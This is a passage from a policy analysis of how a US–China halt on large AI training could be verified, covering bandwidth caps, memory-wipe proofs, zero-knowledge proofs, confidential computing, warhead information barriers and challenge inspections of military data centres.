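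Kimpson also found that the method can fail without warning. If the operator runs some training while the inspectors record the permitted work, the monitor may treat training as normal from then on. Testing the monitor later with known training reveals some of these failures but not all, so inspectors need to control what runs during the original recording. The method helps little at mixed-use sites, because it would flag the permitted training too.

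### Limiting traffic between groups of chips

Inspectors could instead try to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a trained model for users mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart suggested dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

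Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* develops this into a full design. Each group is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, enough to run a model the size of today's largest. The rack's outside connection carries at most one gigabit a second, at least twice what the heaviest legitimate use should need. A router sends each customer's request to a random rack, so that racks can't easily pass work to one another. Nobody has to read the traffic or see the models, which makes the design much less intrusive than recomputation. Developers would have to move web searches and other tools outside the racks.

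Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times as long under these limits. An AI model produced the analysis behind that figure, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. If the cap were ten gigabits a second, the slowdown would be only 35-fold.

A halt has to prevent much smaller jobs as well. By Lucid's own figures, one rack does about 2.9 × 10^17 useful operations a second. With no outside traffic, it would reach the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in four days and its general limit of 10^24 FLOP in 40. Bandwidth limits therefore protect well against a giant new model but poorly against someone quietly improving an existing one inside a rack.

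### Proving that memory is empty

A rack that improves a model has to store the improved weights somewhere. If the operator regularly erased all the rack's memory and reloaded the approved model, the improvements would be lost. Inspectors would need proof of the erasure, since they don't trust the operator's software.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how this works. The inspectors send the rack a starting number, from which it calculates enough random-looking data to fill its memory. They then ask for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allow too little time for the rack to recalculate them. The rack can answer in time only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for anything else. All the memory has to be full at once, or the operator could move the weights between parts of it during the test.

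Amodo's engineers built a working version on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, and measured the main steps on server hardware with H200s. Scaling up those measurements, they estimate that wiping one GB200 tray would take 43 minutes without its disks and about 24 hours with them. A daily wipe without the disks would take up three per cent of the operator's computing time. Including the disks would leave no time for work, so they would have to sit outside the racks, where inspectors can check their contents separately.

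A daily wipe would limit an uninterrupted run on one rack to about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the post-training limit. But a rack could send its improved weights out before each wipe. A one-gigabit-per-second link carries about 11 terabytes a day, more than enough for a model with six trillion one-byte weights. Inspectors would therefore need recomputation to check what leaves the rack, as well as wipes or power readings to deal with what stays inside.

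*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a demanding standard for any such combination. To be confident of slowing training substantially, inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, wipe memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that less than 0.01 per cent of the channel could carry hidden data. A 43-minute memory wipe is too slow to meet this standard, and no known prototype meets any of the three requirements, according to the essay.

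### The 2026 pilots

Amodo Design's pilot combines the taps on its rack of H200s with recomputation by DiFR. The company gives three examples of claims that such systems might verify: that chips are doing inference and no training, that the model in use is one that has passed certain tests, and that a training run is using agreed code and data. These roughly match the inference-only and mixed-use rules. The company has published measurements for hashing and memory wipes, and it hosted the H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson used, but its account of the pilot gives no results for the whole system.

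The government-funded attackers at Lucid's H100 test site decide what to test, which is better than letting a company evaluate its own device. Lucid plans to put a first version of its traffic limits through the same process in the coming months.

Neither project yet reproduces the conditions of a halt, because both are small and the attackers, unlike a state, do not have years to practise on copies of the equipment. The two governments would learn more from a test on a few racks of Huawei's Ascend chips, with Chinese engineers among the attackers, than from another demonstration on Nvidia hardware.

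### What could start now

On the published evidence, the methods stand roughly as follows.

| Method | Ready for use against a state? | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Seals, meters and visits at switched-off sites | Yes | Permission to enter |
| Bandwidth limits | Perhaps within months, against very large training runs | A working version that survives attack |
| Taps and recomputation of inference | No | A trial on a whole data centre and on Chinese chips |
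| Power analysis | Only as an extra warning | Trials on thousands of chips running large models |
| Memory-erasure proofs | No | A complete wipe of a full rack, disks included |
| Recomputation of training | No | A way to detect jobs designed to pass a partial re-run |

Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around technical monitoring until much more research is done. An agreement signed in 2027 would have to rely on physical control instead. Most of the clusters built for training could be switched off, and sites that serve customers could run listed models behind bandwidth limits, with network taps and power probes added as each is shown to work.

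The two governments could then confine permitted training to a few small sites where inspectors are always present. One site with 1,000 H100s could complete more than 1,200 runs of 10^22 FLOP a year, which might cover much medical and industrial work. But it could also exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit in a month, so the inspectors would have to see what each job was for.

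## Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Re-running a sample of a data centre's work requires someone's machines to read records that contain model weights, training data and sometimes military work. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades, because they can't confirm that an object is a real warhead without measuring something secret about it.

### Information barriers for warheads

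American and Russian arms treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, partly because neither country would let the other examine a warhead, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026). An information barrier is meant to make such an examination acceptable by measuring something secret and reporting only an agreed result, such as pass or fail.

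The measurement can work in two ways. An attribute check tests whether the object has certain agreed properties, for example whether it contains more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template check compares the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. Attribute checks are easier to cheat, since a lump of plutonium of the right size might pass. A template check works only if the template is a real warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the template from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles will have put real warheads on them.

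Several countries built working information barriers. American laboratories developed CIVET, which ran jointly written software on simple hardware, and TRIS, which compared radiation readings with a template. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute checks for plutonium from dismantled weapons. At Los Alamos in August 2000, American scientists showed Russian officials a barrier that tested a weapon component for six attributes. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated its own system to American visitors in 2009. That year, British and Norwegian scientists tested a jointly built barrier, using a cobalt source in place of plutonium, with the Norwegians playing the role of the nuclear-armed state.

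No treaty has used any of these methods. Fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018). An information barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier's electronics, which may have millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. That makes the electronics extremely difficult both to certify and to authenticate.

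Kowitt and colleagues use no digital electronics in their barrier, which has about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, that people can X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The barrier fires neutrons through the object and counts those that arrive within two agreed intervals, which correspond to energies that particular isotopes absorb. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam, so the counts don't reveal what the object is made of. A real warhead and the template should still give matching counts through the same foil. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) had already shown that this kind of physical encryption was feasible.

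In tests, the new circuit distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium standing in for a fake. The team has not yet worked out how to certify the parts or authenticate the detector and cables around the circuit. A group at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has proposed its own zero-knowledge protocol for warheads, so China already has experts who understand the idea.

### A sealed cluster for AI

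A circuit of 500 parts could not re-run a language model, so Cankaya instead proposes placing at least three small clusters in a sealed, jointly guarded auditing environment inside the data centre. The owner trusts one cluster, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies another.

Each of the three clusters recomputes the same sampled records. If their outputs match, the result leaves on a cable whose traffic both governments can read. If they differ, nothing leaves and an investigation begins. The heavy arithmetic can run on ordinary, untrusted AI chips because a small trusted processor withholds the recorded answer from them. A compromised chip therefore cannot copy the answer and can pass only by doing the calculation.

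The nuclear programmes looked for one device that both sides could trust. Cankaya's design requires each side to trust only its own cluster and the simple optical parts that carry data between the clusters. That looks more achievable, although nobody has yet built the whole system.

Both kinds of nuclear check have an AI equivalent. An attribute check could confirm that a job used less than 10^23 FLOP, and a template check could confirm that the model in use is one of those listed. The templates could be hashes. Each company would give the other government a hash of every model it had, which would also give Chinese inspectors the first-day record they need of unreleased American models. The sealed cluster would check the weights in use against this list without revealing them to any foreign official, so a company could not use a model it had left off.

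The two governments would also have to decide where to put these clusters. Putting a sealed cluster at every site would keep secret data in the building but give the guards many places to watch. Harack and colleagues consider a shared data centre in a neutral location. It would be easier to guard, but companies and armies would have to send their secrets abroad, which an army would almost certainly refuse to do.

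### How much a pass or fail gives away

Information theory measures leaks in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A more predictable answer carries less. If a check passes with probability *p*, its result carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

If 99.9 per cent of checks pass, each pass-or-fail result reveals an average of about 0.011 bits, or 114 bits for 10,000 checks. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits. Even if each check revealed a full bit, 10,000 checks a day would take about two million years to leak the weights.

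But some secrets are short: an encryption key may have 256 bits, and a single bit can reveal whether a data centre works for the army. The inspectors' own cluster has access to the secret data, so it could leak information through deliberate faults. Cankaya counts one bit per deliberate fault and wants a limit on how many faults the two sides tolerate. This count understates the risk, because which checks fail can also carry information. With up to *k* faults in *n* checks, the number of possible messages is roughly the number of ways to choose *k* checks from *n*.

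| Faults tolerated in 10,000 checks | Most that a malicious device could leak |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 13 bits |
| 10 | 111 bits |
| 100 | About 800 bits |

A hundred tolerated faults would therefore be enough to leak three encryption keys. The owner could reduce the leak by releasing one combined pass-or-fail result a week, which would reveal at most 52 bits a year, however many checks each result combined. But inspectors would learn of a problem up to a week late and would not know at first which record had failed.

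The choice of questions matters as much as the number of answers, so the agreement should fix the questions in advance. If inspectors could ask whether a training run exceeded any figure they chose, they could halve the possible range with each answer, and twenty answers would locate the run's size to one part in a million.

Macdonald and Kemp offer a fuller measure, which also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. If Θ is the secret and *X* the result of a check, the inspector learns on average

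*I*(Θ; *X*) + *D*(*p*_true(*X*) ‖ *p*_0(*X*)) bits.

The first term is the information the result contains about the secret. The second measures how far the inspector's expectations, *p*_0, were from the true probabilities. Repeated checks of the same thing usually reveal less each time. The owner can calculate the first term but has to guess the second, which has no general upper limit. If inspectors found Chinese military AI weaker than Washington supposes, the second term would include that leak, and Beijing could not calculate it without knowing what American intelligence believes.

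### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for the inspectors' machines to handle secret data. The prover has a public *statement* and a secret *witness* that makes the statement true. It first sends a *commitment*, which fixes its secret values without showing them, and then answers questions it could not predict.

In a toy version, every number is a remainder after division by 77. The statement is "I know a number whose square is 23." The witness is 10, because 10 × 10 = 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.

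1. The prover picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36. This is the commitment.
2. The inspector tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the prover reveals 6, and the inspector checks that its square is 36.
4. If it lands tails, the prover reveals 6 × 10 = 60. The inspector checks that 60 × 60 equals 36 × 23, and both do leave a remainder of 58.

They repeat this with a new random number each time. A real version would replace 77 with a number hundreds of digits long, so that nobody could find the witness by trying every possibility.

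A good protocol has three properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover, who knows the 10, always passes. *Soundness* means that a cheat almost always fails. Anyone who could answer both heads and tails could divide 60 by 6 and get 10, so a cheat who doesn't know the witness can prepare for only one and passes half the time. The cheat's chance of passing 20 rounds is (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576. *Zero knowledge* means that the inspector learns only that the statement is true. In each round the inspector sees either a random number or that number multiplied by the secret, never both. Anyone could forge a convincing record of the game by choosing the coin tosses first, so the record can't contain anything about the secret.

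For an AI model, the witness includes the weights and every intermediate value in the calculation. The statement might be that a named program, run with the committed weights, produced a certain output. Most of the calculation is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck technique lets the inspector check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds, each of which halves the number of terms. Designers usually replace the inspector's coin tosses with a hash, so that the proof becomes a file anyone can check later.

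### What a proof could establish about a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang set out the most ambitious plan in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Before training starts, the developer publishes hashes of the training procedure, the data set and the starting weights. During the run it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. The inspectors then pick steps at random, and the developer proves that each one followed the declared procedure. If at least one per cent of the numbers in a result are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 1 in 10^20.

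The design could support several claims that matter to a halt:

- **Total FLOP.** Every step adds its FLOP to a running total, and the proof fails if the total passes the limit.
- **A named program.** The developer followed the procedure it committed to, and did not, for example, add a stage of reinforcement learning.
- **An approved data set.** The training data matches the published hash, or a public filter flags no more than an agreed share of it.

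The design of the model stays secret, apart from its number of layers and rough size.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Baker and colleagues reported an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Most of the difference comes from proving random samples instead of every operation. The new estimate is for a system that doesn't exist, and its designers expect a proof of concept to take about three years. They also list 13 unsolved problems.

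The plan's first version would not cover reinforcement learning after the main training run, training across several data centres, or models that use only part of their network for each word, as many leading ones do. Anyone trying to cheat would be especially interested in the first two. The plan would be better suited to the small, approved training runs that a halt allows than to the runs it forbids.

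*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove what a finished model can do without examining how the developer trained it. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score. This order stops the developer from tuning the model to the test. But a halt requires showing that a model's ability is below a limit, and the method is less good at showing this than at showing that a model is capable, because a developer could train a strong model to do badly on the kind of test it expects.

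### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Checking a proof takes little computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the final proof for a training run was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in about a fifth of a second. Making the proof takes much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects published figures on the resources needed and reports its own tests of six systems.

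| What the proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Text generated by small models | 124 million to 270 million | About a minute for 86 to 174 tokens |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 7 billion | About 25 minutes, extrapolated from one layer |
| One pass over 512 tokens, main operations only | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| One fine-tuning step | 7 billion | 253 seconds |
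| One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 327 seconds |

Proving one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model took about 250 times as long as running it. The fine-tuning step took 11,000 times as long with a proof as without one. *VeriLoRA* (2025), which describes that system, had reported a slowdown of about 1,000 times.

The company Attestable says it has done far better. It announced in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100. However, it has not named its proof system or published the proving time and memory needed, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out, and outsiders can't rerun the test.

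This overhead rules out proving every step of a large job. A permitted training run of 10^22 FLOP takes 1,000 H100s about seven hours. With a thousandfold slowdown, the same chips would need more than nine months to prove the whole run.

Despite the slowdowns, proofs of inference look closer to practical use if only a sample of records has to be proved. The earlier estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s was about ten checks a day to catch forbidden post-training within a year. The fastest published figure for a full pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model is 803 seconds on one older Nvidia chip, so ten proofs would take that chip just over two hours. If proving time grows in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-parameter model would take about 17 hours per proof, and eight chips could keep up. These estimates hold only if each record covers one such pass and the proof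 fits in memory, which is often the first limit these systems reach.

Soundness also depends on the software. Xia and colleagues found that their modified version of one prover still accepted proofs after they altered the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A treaty would need code that both governments had spent a long time trying to break.

### Confidential computing

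Confidential computing is an alternative that takes less computation. The chip runs a job in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, then uses a key installed by the manufacturer to sign a report of which code it ran. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs safety tests this way for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which the developer commits to intermediate results and later re-runs samples on protected hardware. This system slows training by 11 to 36 per cent.

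Everyone who relies on a chip's signed reports has to trust the chip maker. Anyone who obtains the signing key, including a government that can compel the manufacturer, can sign false reports. Nvidia also does not intend the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would hold out against a well-resourced state.

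| Method | What the owner must trust | What the inspectors must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed cluster | Guards, and filters on the outgoing cable | Their own cluster | A small extra cluster for each site |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics and open software | The same | Hundreds to thousands of times the work proved |
| Confidential computing | The chip maker | The chip maker | Roughly 10 to 40 per cent in one training system |

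Confidential computing could be a useful extra check, but it brings back the dispute over whose chips to trust, so neither government should accept it as the only means of verification.

### Work that nobody submits

All three methods can check only the work that a state submits to them. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, produces a valid proof for every job they run, and hides another 10,000 chips elsewhere. The hidden chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and every proof would still be valid. Baker and colleagues separate checking declared computing from ruling out undeclared computing. Cryptography helps only with the first, so ruling out undeclared computing still depends on counting chips and searching for hidden sites.

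A state could also hide work on declared chips. Xia and colleagues warn that a company can choose weights that make a large model behave like a much smaller one. A proof would confirm that the declared model produced the output, but the company could have obtained the same output with far less computing. Suppose it declares that 1,000 chips spent the day running the model when 100 would have been enough. It could use the other 900 for forbidden training while the records showed them as busy. Requiring the model to be on the first-day list would not prevent this, because a state could include such a model when the list is made. Inspectors would need to test how much computing each listed model requires, and use power readings or memory wipes to look for work missing from the records.

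### Which objections these tools answer

| Objection | How far the tools answer it |
|---|---|
| American companies fear that inspectors will copy weights or training methods | Almost fully, apart from a model's rough size |
| Beijing objects to monitoring that runs on American-controlled chips | Largely, if it uses proofs or its own cluster; confidential computing on Nvidia chips makes it worse |
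| Both governments want to hide what their military computers do | Partly |
| Washington fears a covert Chinese programme | Hardly at all |
| Beijing fears that a halt would lock in the American lead | Not at all |

The military objection is the hardest to judge. A pass-or-fail check can hide whether an army's chips are planning logistics or guiding missiles, but someone still has to install taps and guard the equipment, and their presence would reveal where the site is and roughly how much computing it has. A government could combine the proofs from many sites into one national result so that the other side would not know which site had done which job, though it would still know where the sites are.

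The tools would also ease two problems for the United States. A company that sends a proof doesn't have to admit a foreign inspector, so fewer checks would need a warrant. One of Mahley's complaints about the bioweapons protocol was that companies would look guilty if they hid information, but a company no longer looks guilty when everyone hides the same things under agreed rules.

Some Chinese and Western experts are open to this approach. Shih and colleagues list proof-based verification as one of three complementary methods that the United States and China could develop. Sealed clusters should come first, because they need no advance in mathematics and could check models too large for today's proofs. The first trial could use a model that anyone can download, so that neither side would lose a secret if the cluster leaked.

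## Inspecting undeclared and military sites

Neither cryptography nor a chip count can rule out a hidden cluster. If American analysts come to believe there is one on a Chinese army base, either inspectors will have to visit the base or Washington will have to accept that it can't resolve the suspicion.

Confining inspectors to declared sites is the less intrusive choice. The two governments can agree on rules for each building before anyone arrives, and neither can use an inspection to get into the other's missile bases. Belfield describes an unintrusive form of monitoring in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be running undeclared training, and the auditors learn nothing else about its work. But they can't challenge chips they don't know exist, so a government that meant to cheat would do so at an undeclared site.

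A right to inspect anywhere would cover that case. But it would also give each government legal access to the other's most secret buildings, so the details of the inspection procedure matter.

### The chemical weapons procedure

The fullest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection, set out in its article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. A member government can request an inspection of "any facility or location" on another member's territory through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The requesting government must describe the suspected breach and provide the information behind its suspicion.

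The inspection goes ahead without anyone's approval unless three-quarters of the OPCW Executive Council's 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Blocking it takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if at least 11 members don't vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

An annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable for a site that the host has not declared:

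1. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. None of them may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused state.
2. Within 12 hours of their landing, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
3. Within 24 hours, it accepts the boundary that the accuser drew or proposes a larger one.
4. By hour 36, it brings the inspectors to the boundary, where they can film the exits and take air and soil samples.
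5. If the two sides still disagree about the boundary, they have another 72 hours to negotiate, after which the host's version applies.
6. By hour 108, the host lets the inspectors in. They can stay for up to 84 hours.

The host can have five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. For most declared plants, inspectors reach the boundary within 24 hours of landing and enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

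Once inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access, a set of rules that lets it protect sensitive things while still answering the inspectors' question. It can remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random rather than see them all. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

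### Other ways to authorise an inspection

The nuclear test-ban treaty reverses the default by requiring its council to approve each inspection by vote. The treaty has not entered into force, so nobody has used the procedure.

IAEA inspectors have two procedures for looking beyond declared nuclear material. They can request a *special inspection* when a state's information is inconsistent, but the extra access requires the state's agreement unless the agency's board declares the matter urgent. The IAEA demanded one in North Korea in 1993 in response to intelligence about undeclared plutonium, a case Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. North Korea refused and announced a month later that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Complementary access*, which the Additional Protocol introduced, is more routine. IAEA staff decide where to go without accusing the state of anything, and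 they can take environmental samples at places it has not declared. If the state can't admit them, it has to offer a nearby location or another way to answer their question.

| Procedure | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | The accuser, unless three-quarters of the council object | About five days from notice to entry |
| Test-ban inspection | At least 30 of 51 council members, within 96 hours | Inspectors arrive within six days of the request |
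| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA and the state together, or the board if urgent | None fixed |
| IAEA complementary access | IAEA staff | 24 hours' notice, or two hours during another visit to the same site |

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for improvised missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

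Syria was the obvious place to use a challenge inspection. After a gas attack killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, the United States bombed Syrian sites without first requesting one. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) examines why. One common explanation is that Russia protected Syria. FDD (2021) accuses Russia of using the OPCW to shield the Syrian government and says some members were unwilling to challenge Moscow.

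That can't be the whole explanation, because Russia would have needed 31 votes to stop an inspection. A powerful ally is more useful afterwards, when the council decides how to respond to a damning report. The procedure also discourages accusers in other ways: they have to reveal some of their intelligence, the accused gets days to clean up, and a search that finds nothing clears a rival they still suspect. A state has to make the request, because the OPCW's director-general can't ask to investigate a suspicious site on their own authority, as an earlier memo from FDD (2021) explains. After so many years without a request, the first one would itself cause a diplomatic crisis.

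Governments are being just as cautious over Sudan. According to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), the OPCW's council is examining allegations that the Sudanese army used chlorine as a weapon. The Washington Post has reported evidence of a secret chlorine stockpile, which is what negotiators designed challenge inspections to find. So far, some members have asked Sudan for an explanation, a gentler step than a challenge inspection that the same article allows, according to the Russian state news report *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (Sputnik, 2026).

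A halt shouldn't depend on an inspection procedure that governments are afraid to use. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### What 33 treaties show about inspectors

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database at Uppsala University to analyse 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties used their own inspectors for 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties. International institutions supplied the inspectors for 4.9 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms and 47.4 per cent of the multilateral ones. If every mechanism was either bilateral or multilateral, those percentages imply that institutions supplied inspectors for 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones.

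All ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties. Institutions used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

If a deal between Washington and Beijing followed the choices of earlier negotiators, Americans and Chinese would inspect each other and promise not to blind each other's satellites. But a count of mechanisms doesn't show which ones worked or how often inspectors used each right. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name are all between Washington and Moscow, so many of the 61 mechanisms probably reflect a single relationship. The analysis also assumes a multilateral AI treaty and sets aside whether the United States and China would agree to one.

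### The veto in the draft treaty

The treaty drafted at MIRI seems, at first, to provide strong powers to inspect undeclared and military sites. Either government could request a challenge inspection based on credible information. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council calling for the inspection, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

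Scher and colleagues write that an inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council". The United States and China would be the council's only initial members, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. MIRI's 2026 summary describes the same unanimity rule. The inspected government must also approve the inspectors, which gives it a second way to obstruct an inspection.

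*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, required only a majority of the council. If the United States and China were the only members, a majority would still require both to agree, so returning to that rule would help only if other countries joined.

The veto is also hard to reconcile with the draft's provision for force as a last resort, which the council would review but not have to approve. On that reading, a government could attack a building without its rival's permission, even though it would need that permission to inspect it.

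The drafters of a halt agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a council vote to stop it. Neither government could be the judge, so the votes would have to belong to a panel from countries that both accept. On a seven-member panel, stopping an inspection would take six votes. Alternatively, the drafters could let inspections go ahead without a vote and limit how many each side can request, as the nuclear arms treaties did.

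### Inside a Chinese military data centre

Suppose satellites show a new hall on an army base in western China with 14 MW of cooling, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Beijing has declared no AI chips there and says the hall handles military communications. Suppose also that the agreement keeps the draft's 24-hour limit, counts the 24 hours from the request, replaces the veto with a panel, and borrows managed access from the chemical weapons rules.

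The inspectors only need to determine whether the hall contains more than 16 unregistered H100-equivalents. They don't have to find out what any machine computes, because an undeclared cluster of that size would break the draft's rules whatever it was doing.

| Hour | What the inspectors do | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receive the American request, with coordinates, a boundary and thermal images | Stops equipment leaving and preserves its electricity records |
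| 0–12 | Travel to the base from the declared sites where they already work | Explains the hall to the panel, which can stop the request |
| 12 | Search outgoing vehicles and bags, and put meters on the power feeds | Removes papers and covers screens |
| 18 | Study a plan of the building and say where they want to go | Marks the rooms it wants to protect |
| 24 | Count the racks, inspect the cooling plant and choose racks at random | Opens the chosen racks, with disks and labels covered |
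| 48 | Sign a short joint result | Signs it or records its objections |

The chemical weapons timetable would be far too slow to stop a host from removing AI servers before inspectors arrived. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers. If two people need 15 minutes to remove a server, 50 pairs could remove them all in a little over six hours. The servers would weigh about 160 tonnes in total. Under the chemical weapons rules, the host could have 24 hours before it had to record any vehicle, and inspectors could never search people or private cars leaving the site. Inspectors already living in China could reach the gate much sooner than a team flying in from abroad, but satellites would have to watch the exits for the first few hours.

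A data hall would still contain evidence after the host emptied it. The host can move chips overnight, but not the transformers and cooling pipes for 14 MW. Electricity records would show whether power use had dropped sharply just after the inspection request arrived. A drop alone wouldn't prove cheating, since an army might turn off secret equipment before visitors came.

If the machines are running, inspectors can check the power meters against the cooling system, because nearly all the electricity that a computer uses becomes heat. The heat that cooling water carries away is

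*P* = *m* × *c* × Δ*T*,

where *m* is the mass of water flowing each second, *c* is about 4.2 kJ per kilogram per degree, and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 degrees, 1 MW of heat needs about 24 litres a second. If the meters show 3 MW going in and the water carries out 14 MW, the hall has another power supply.

If the machines are off, the inspectors have to open racks. Suppose the hall has 400 racks and an AI rack holds 32 H100s.

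| Undeclared H100s | Racks they would fill | Racks to open for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 313 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 35 |
| 100 | 4 | 211 |
| 17 | 1 | 380 |

At 15 minutes a rack, one team could open 35 racks in about nine hours. Newer racks hold 72 chips each, so 1,000 chips would fill only 14 racks, and inspectors would have to open 76 racks rather than 35. A random check therefore works well for testing the suspicion that prompted the request, but it is unlikely to find a single rack. Inspectors would have to open almost everything at a military site to enforce the 16-chip limit.

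The visit could end in four ways:

- **No AI chips, and equipment that explains the power and cooling.** This settles the suspicion about the hall, though not about the rest of the country.
- **AI chips that are on the register but listed elsewhere.** Beijing has broken the reporting rules and must add the site to its declaration, where normal monitoring can begin.
- **AI chips that are not on the register.** This is a breach, and Beijing has to explain where they came from.
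- **Empty racks and 14 MW of cooling.** Nothing is settled. The inspectors could seal most of the power supply and return without a new request.

No result would show whether the chips had completed a forbidden run the month before.

### The same request in Virginia

Suppose Beijing suspects a windowless building in Virginia that a cloud company owns and an American intelligence agency rents. Chinese analysts would have an easier start than the Americans did, because planning permits and utility filings are often public. Getting inside would be harder. If Congress copied its chemical weapons law, the president could refuse the inspection or the company could insist on a warrant, and the 24-hour limit could easily pass before a judge ruled. Inspecting a government-owned building would be legally simpler, since the government can consent to a search of its own property.

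Searching employees' bags at the gate would raise the same constitutional problem. If the utility agreed, officials could at least start metering the power immediately from a substation outside the fence.

The inspection itself would also be harder. American agencies already run commercial models on classified computers, and a halt would let them continue, so the inspectors would expect to find thousands of AI chips. They would have to confirm that every chip was on the register, but the agency might regard the total as secret. To address this, Washington could give Beijing a separate hash, before the halt began, for each place in the building where a rack could stand. Each hash would be made from a list of the chips there and a random number, and dummy entries would hide the true total. When the inspectors picked 35 racks, the agency would reveal only those 35 entries. China would learn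 whether the list was accurate without learning the total, provided that the inspectors were neutral and reported only the result.

Even then, they would know only that the chips were declared. To find out what the chips compute, they would need power readings or a sealed cluster. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites have more automated monitoring and less physical access, but they admit that other parties might consider this unfair. Giving both armies the same terms from the start would be fairest. Each would declare that a hall exists, submit a hashed inventory and accept an occasional random check. China would gain more from this than from a right to surprise inspections that an American judge could delay.

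### Possible compromises

An annual quota would remove the need for a vote. The draft treaty already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, and New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. If both governments expected to use all 20 every year, a request would no longer be an accusation, which would remove one of the main reasons nobody uses the chemical weapons procedure. A quota's effectiveness depends on intelligence. If one of 200 suspicious halls hides a covert programme, 20 visits chosen at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If analysts can narrow the list to 40, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

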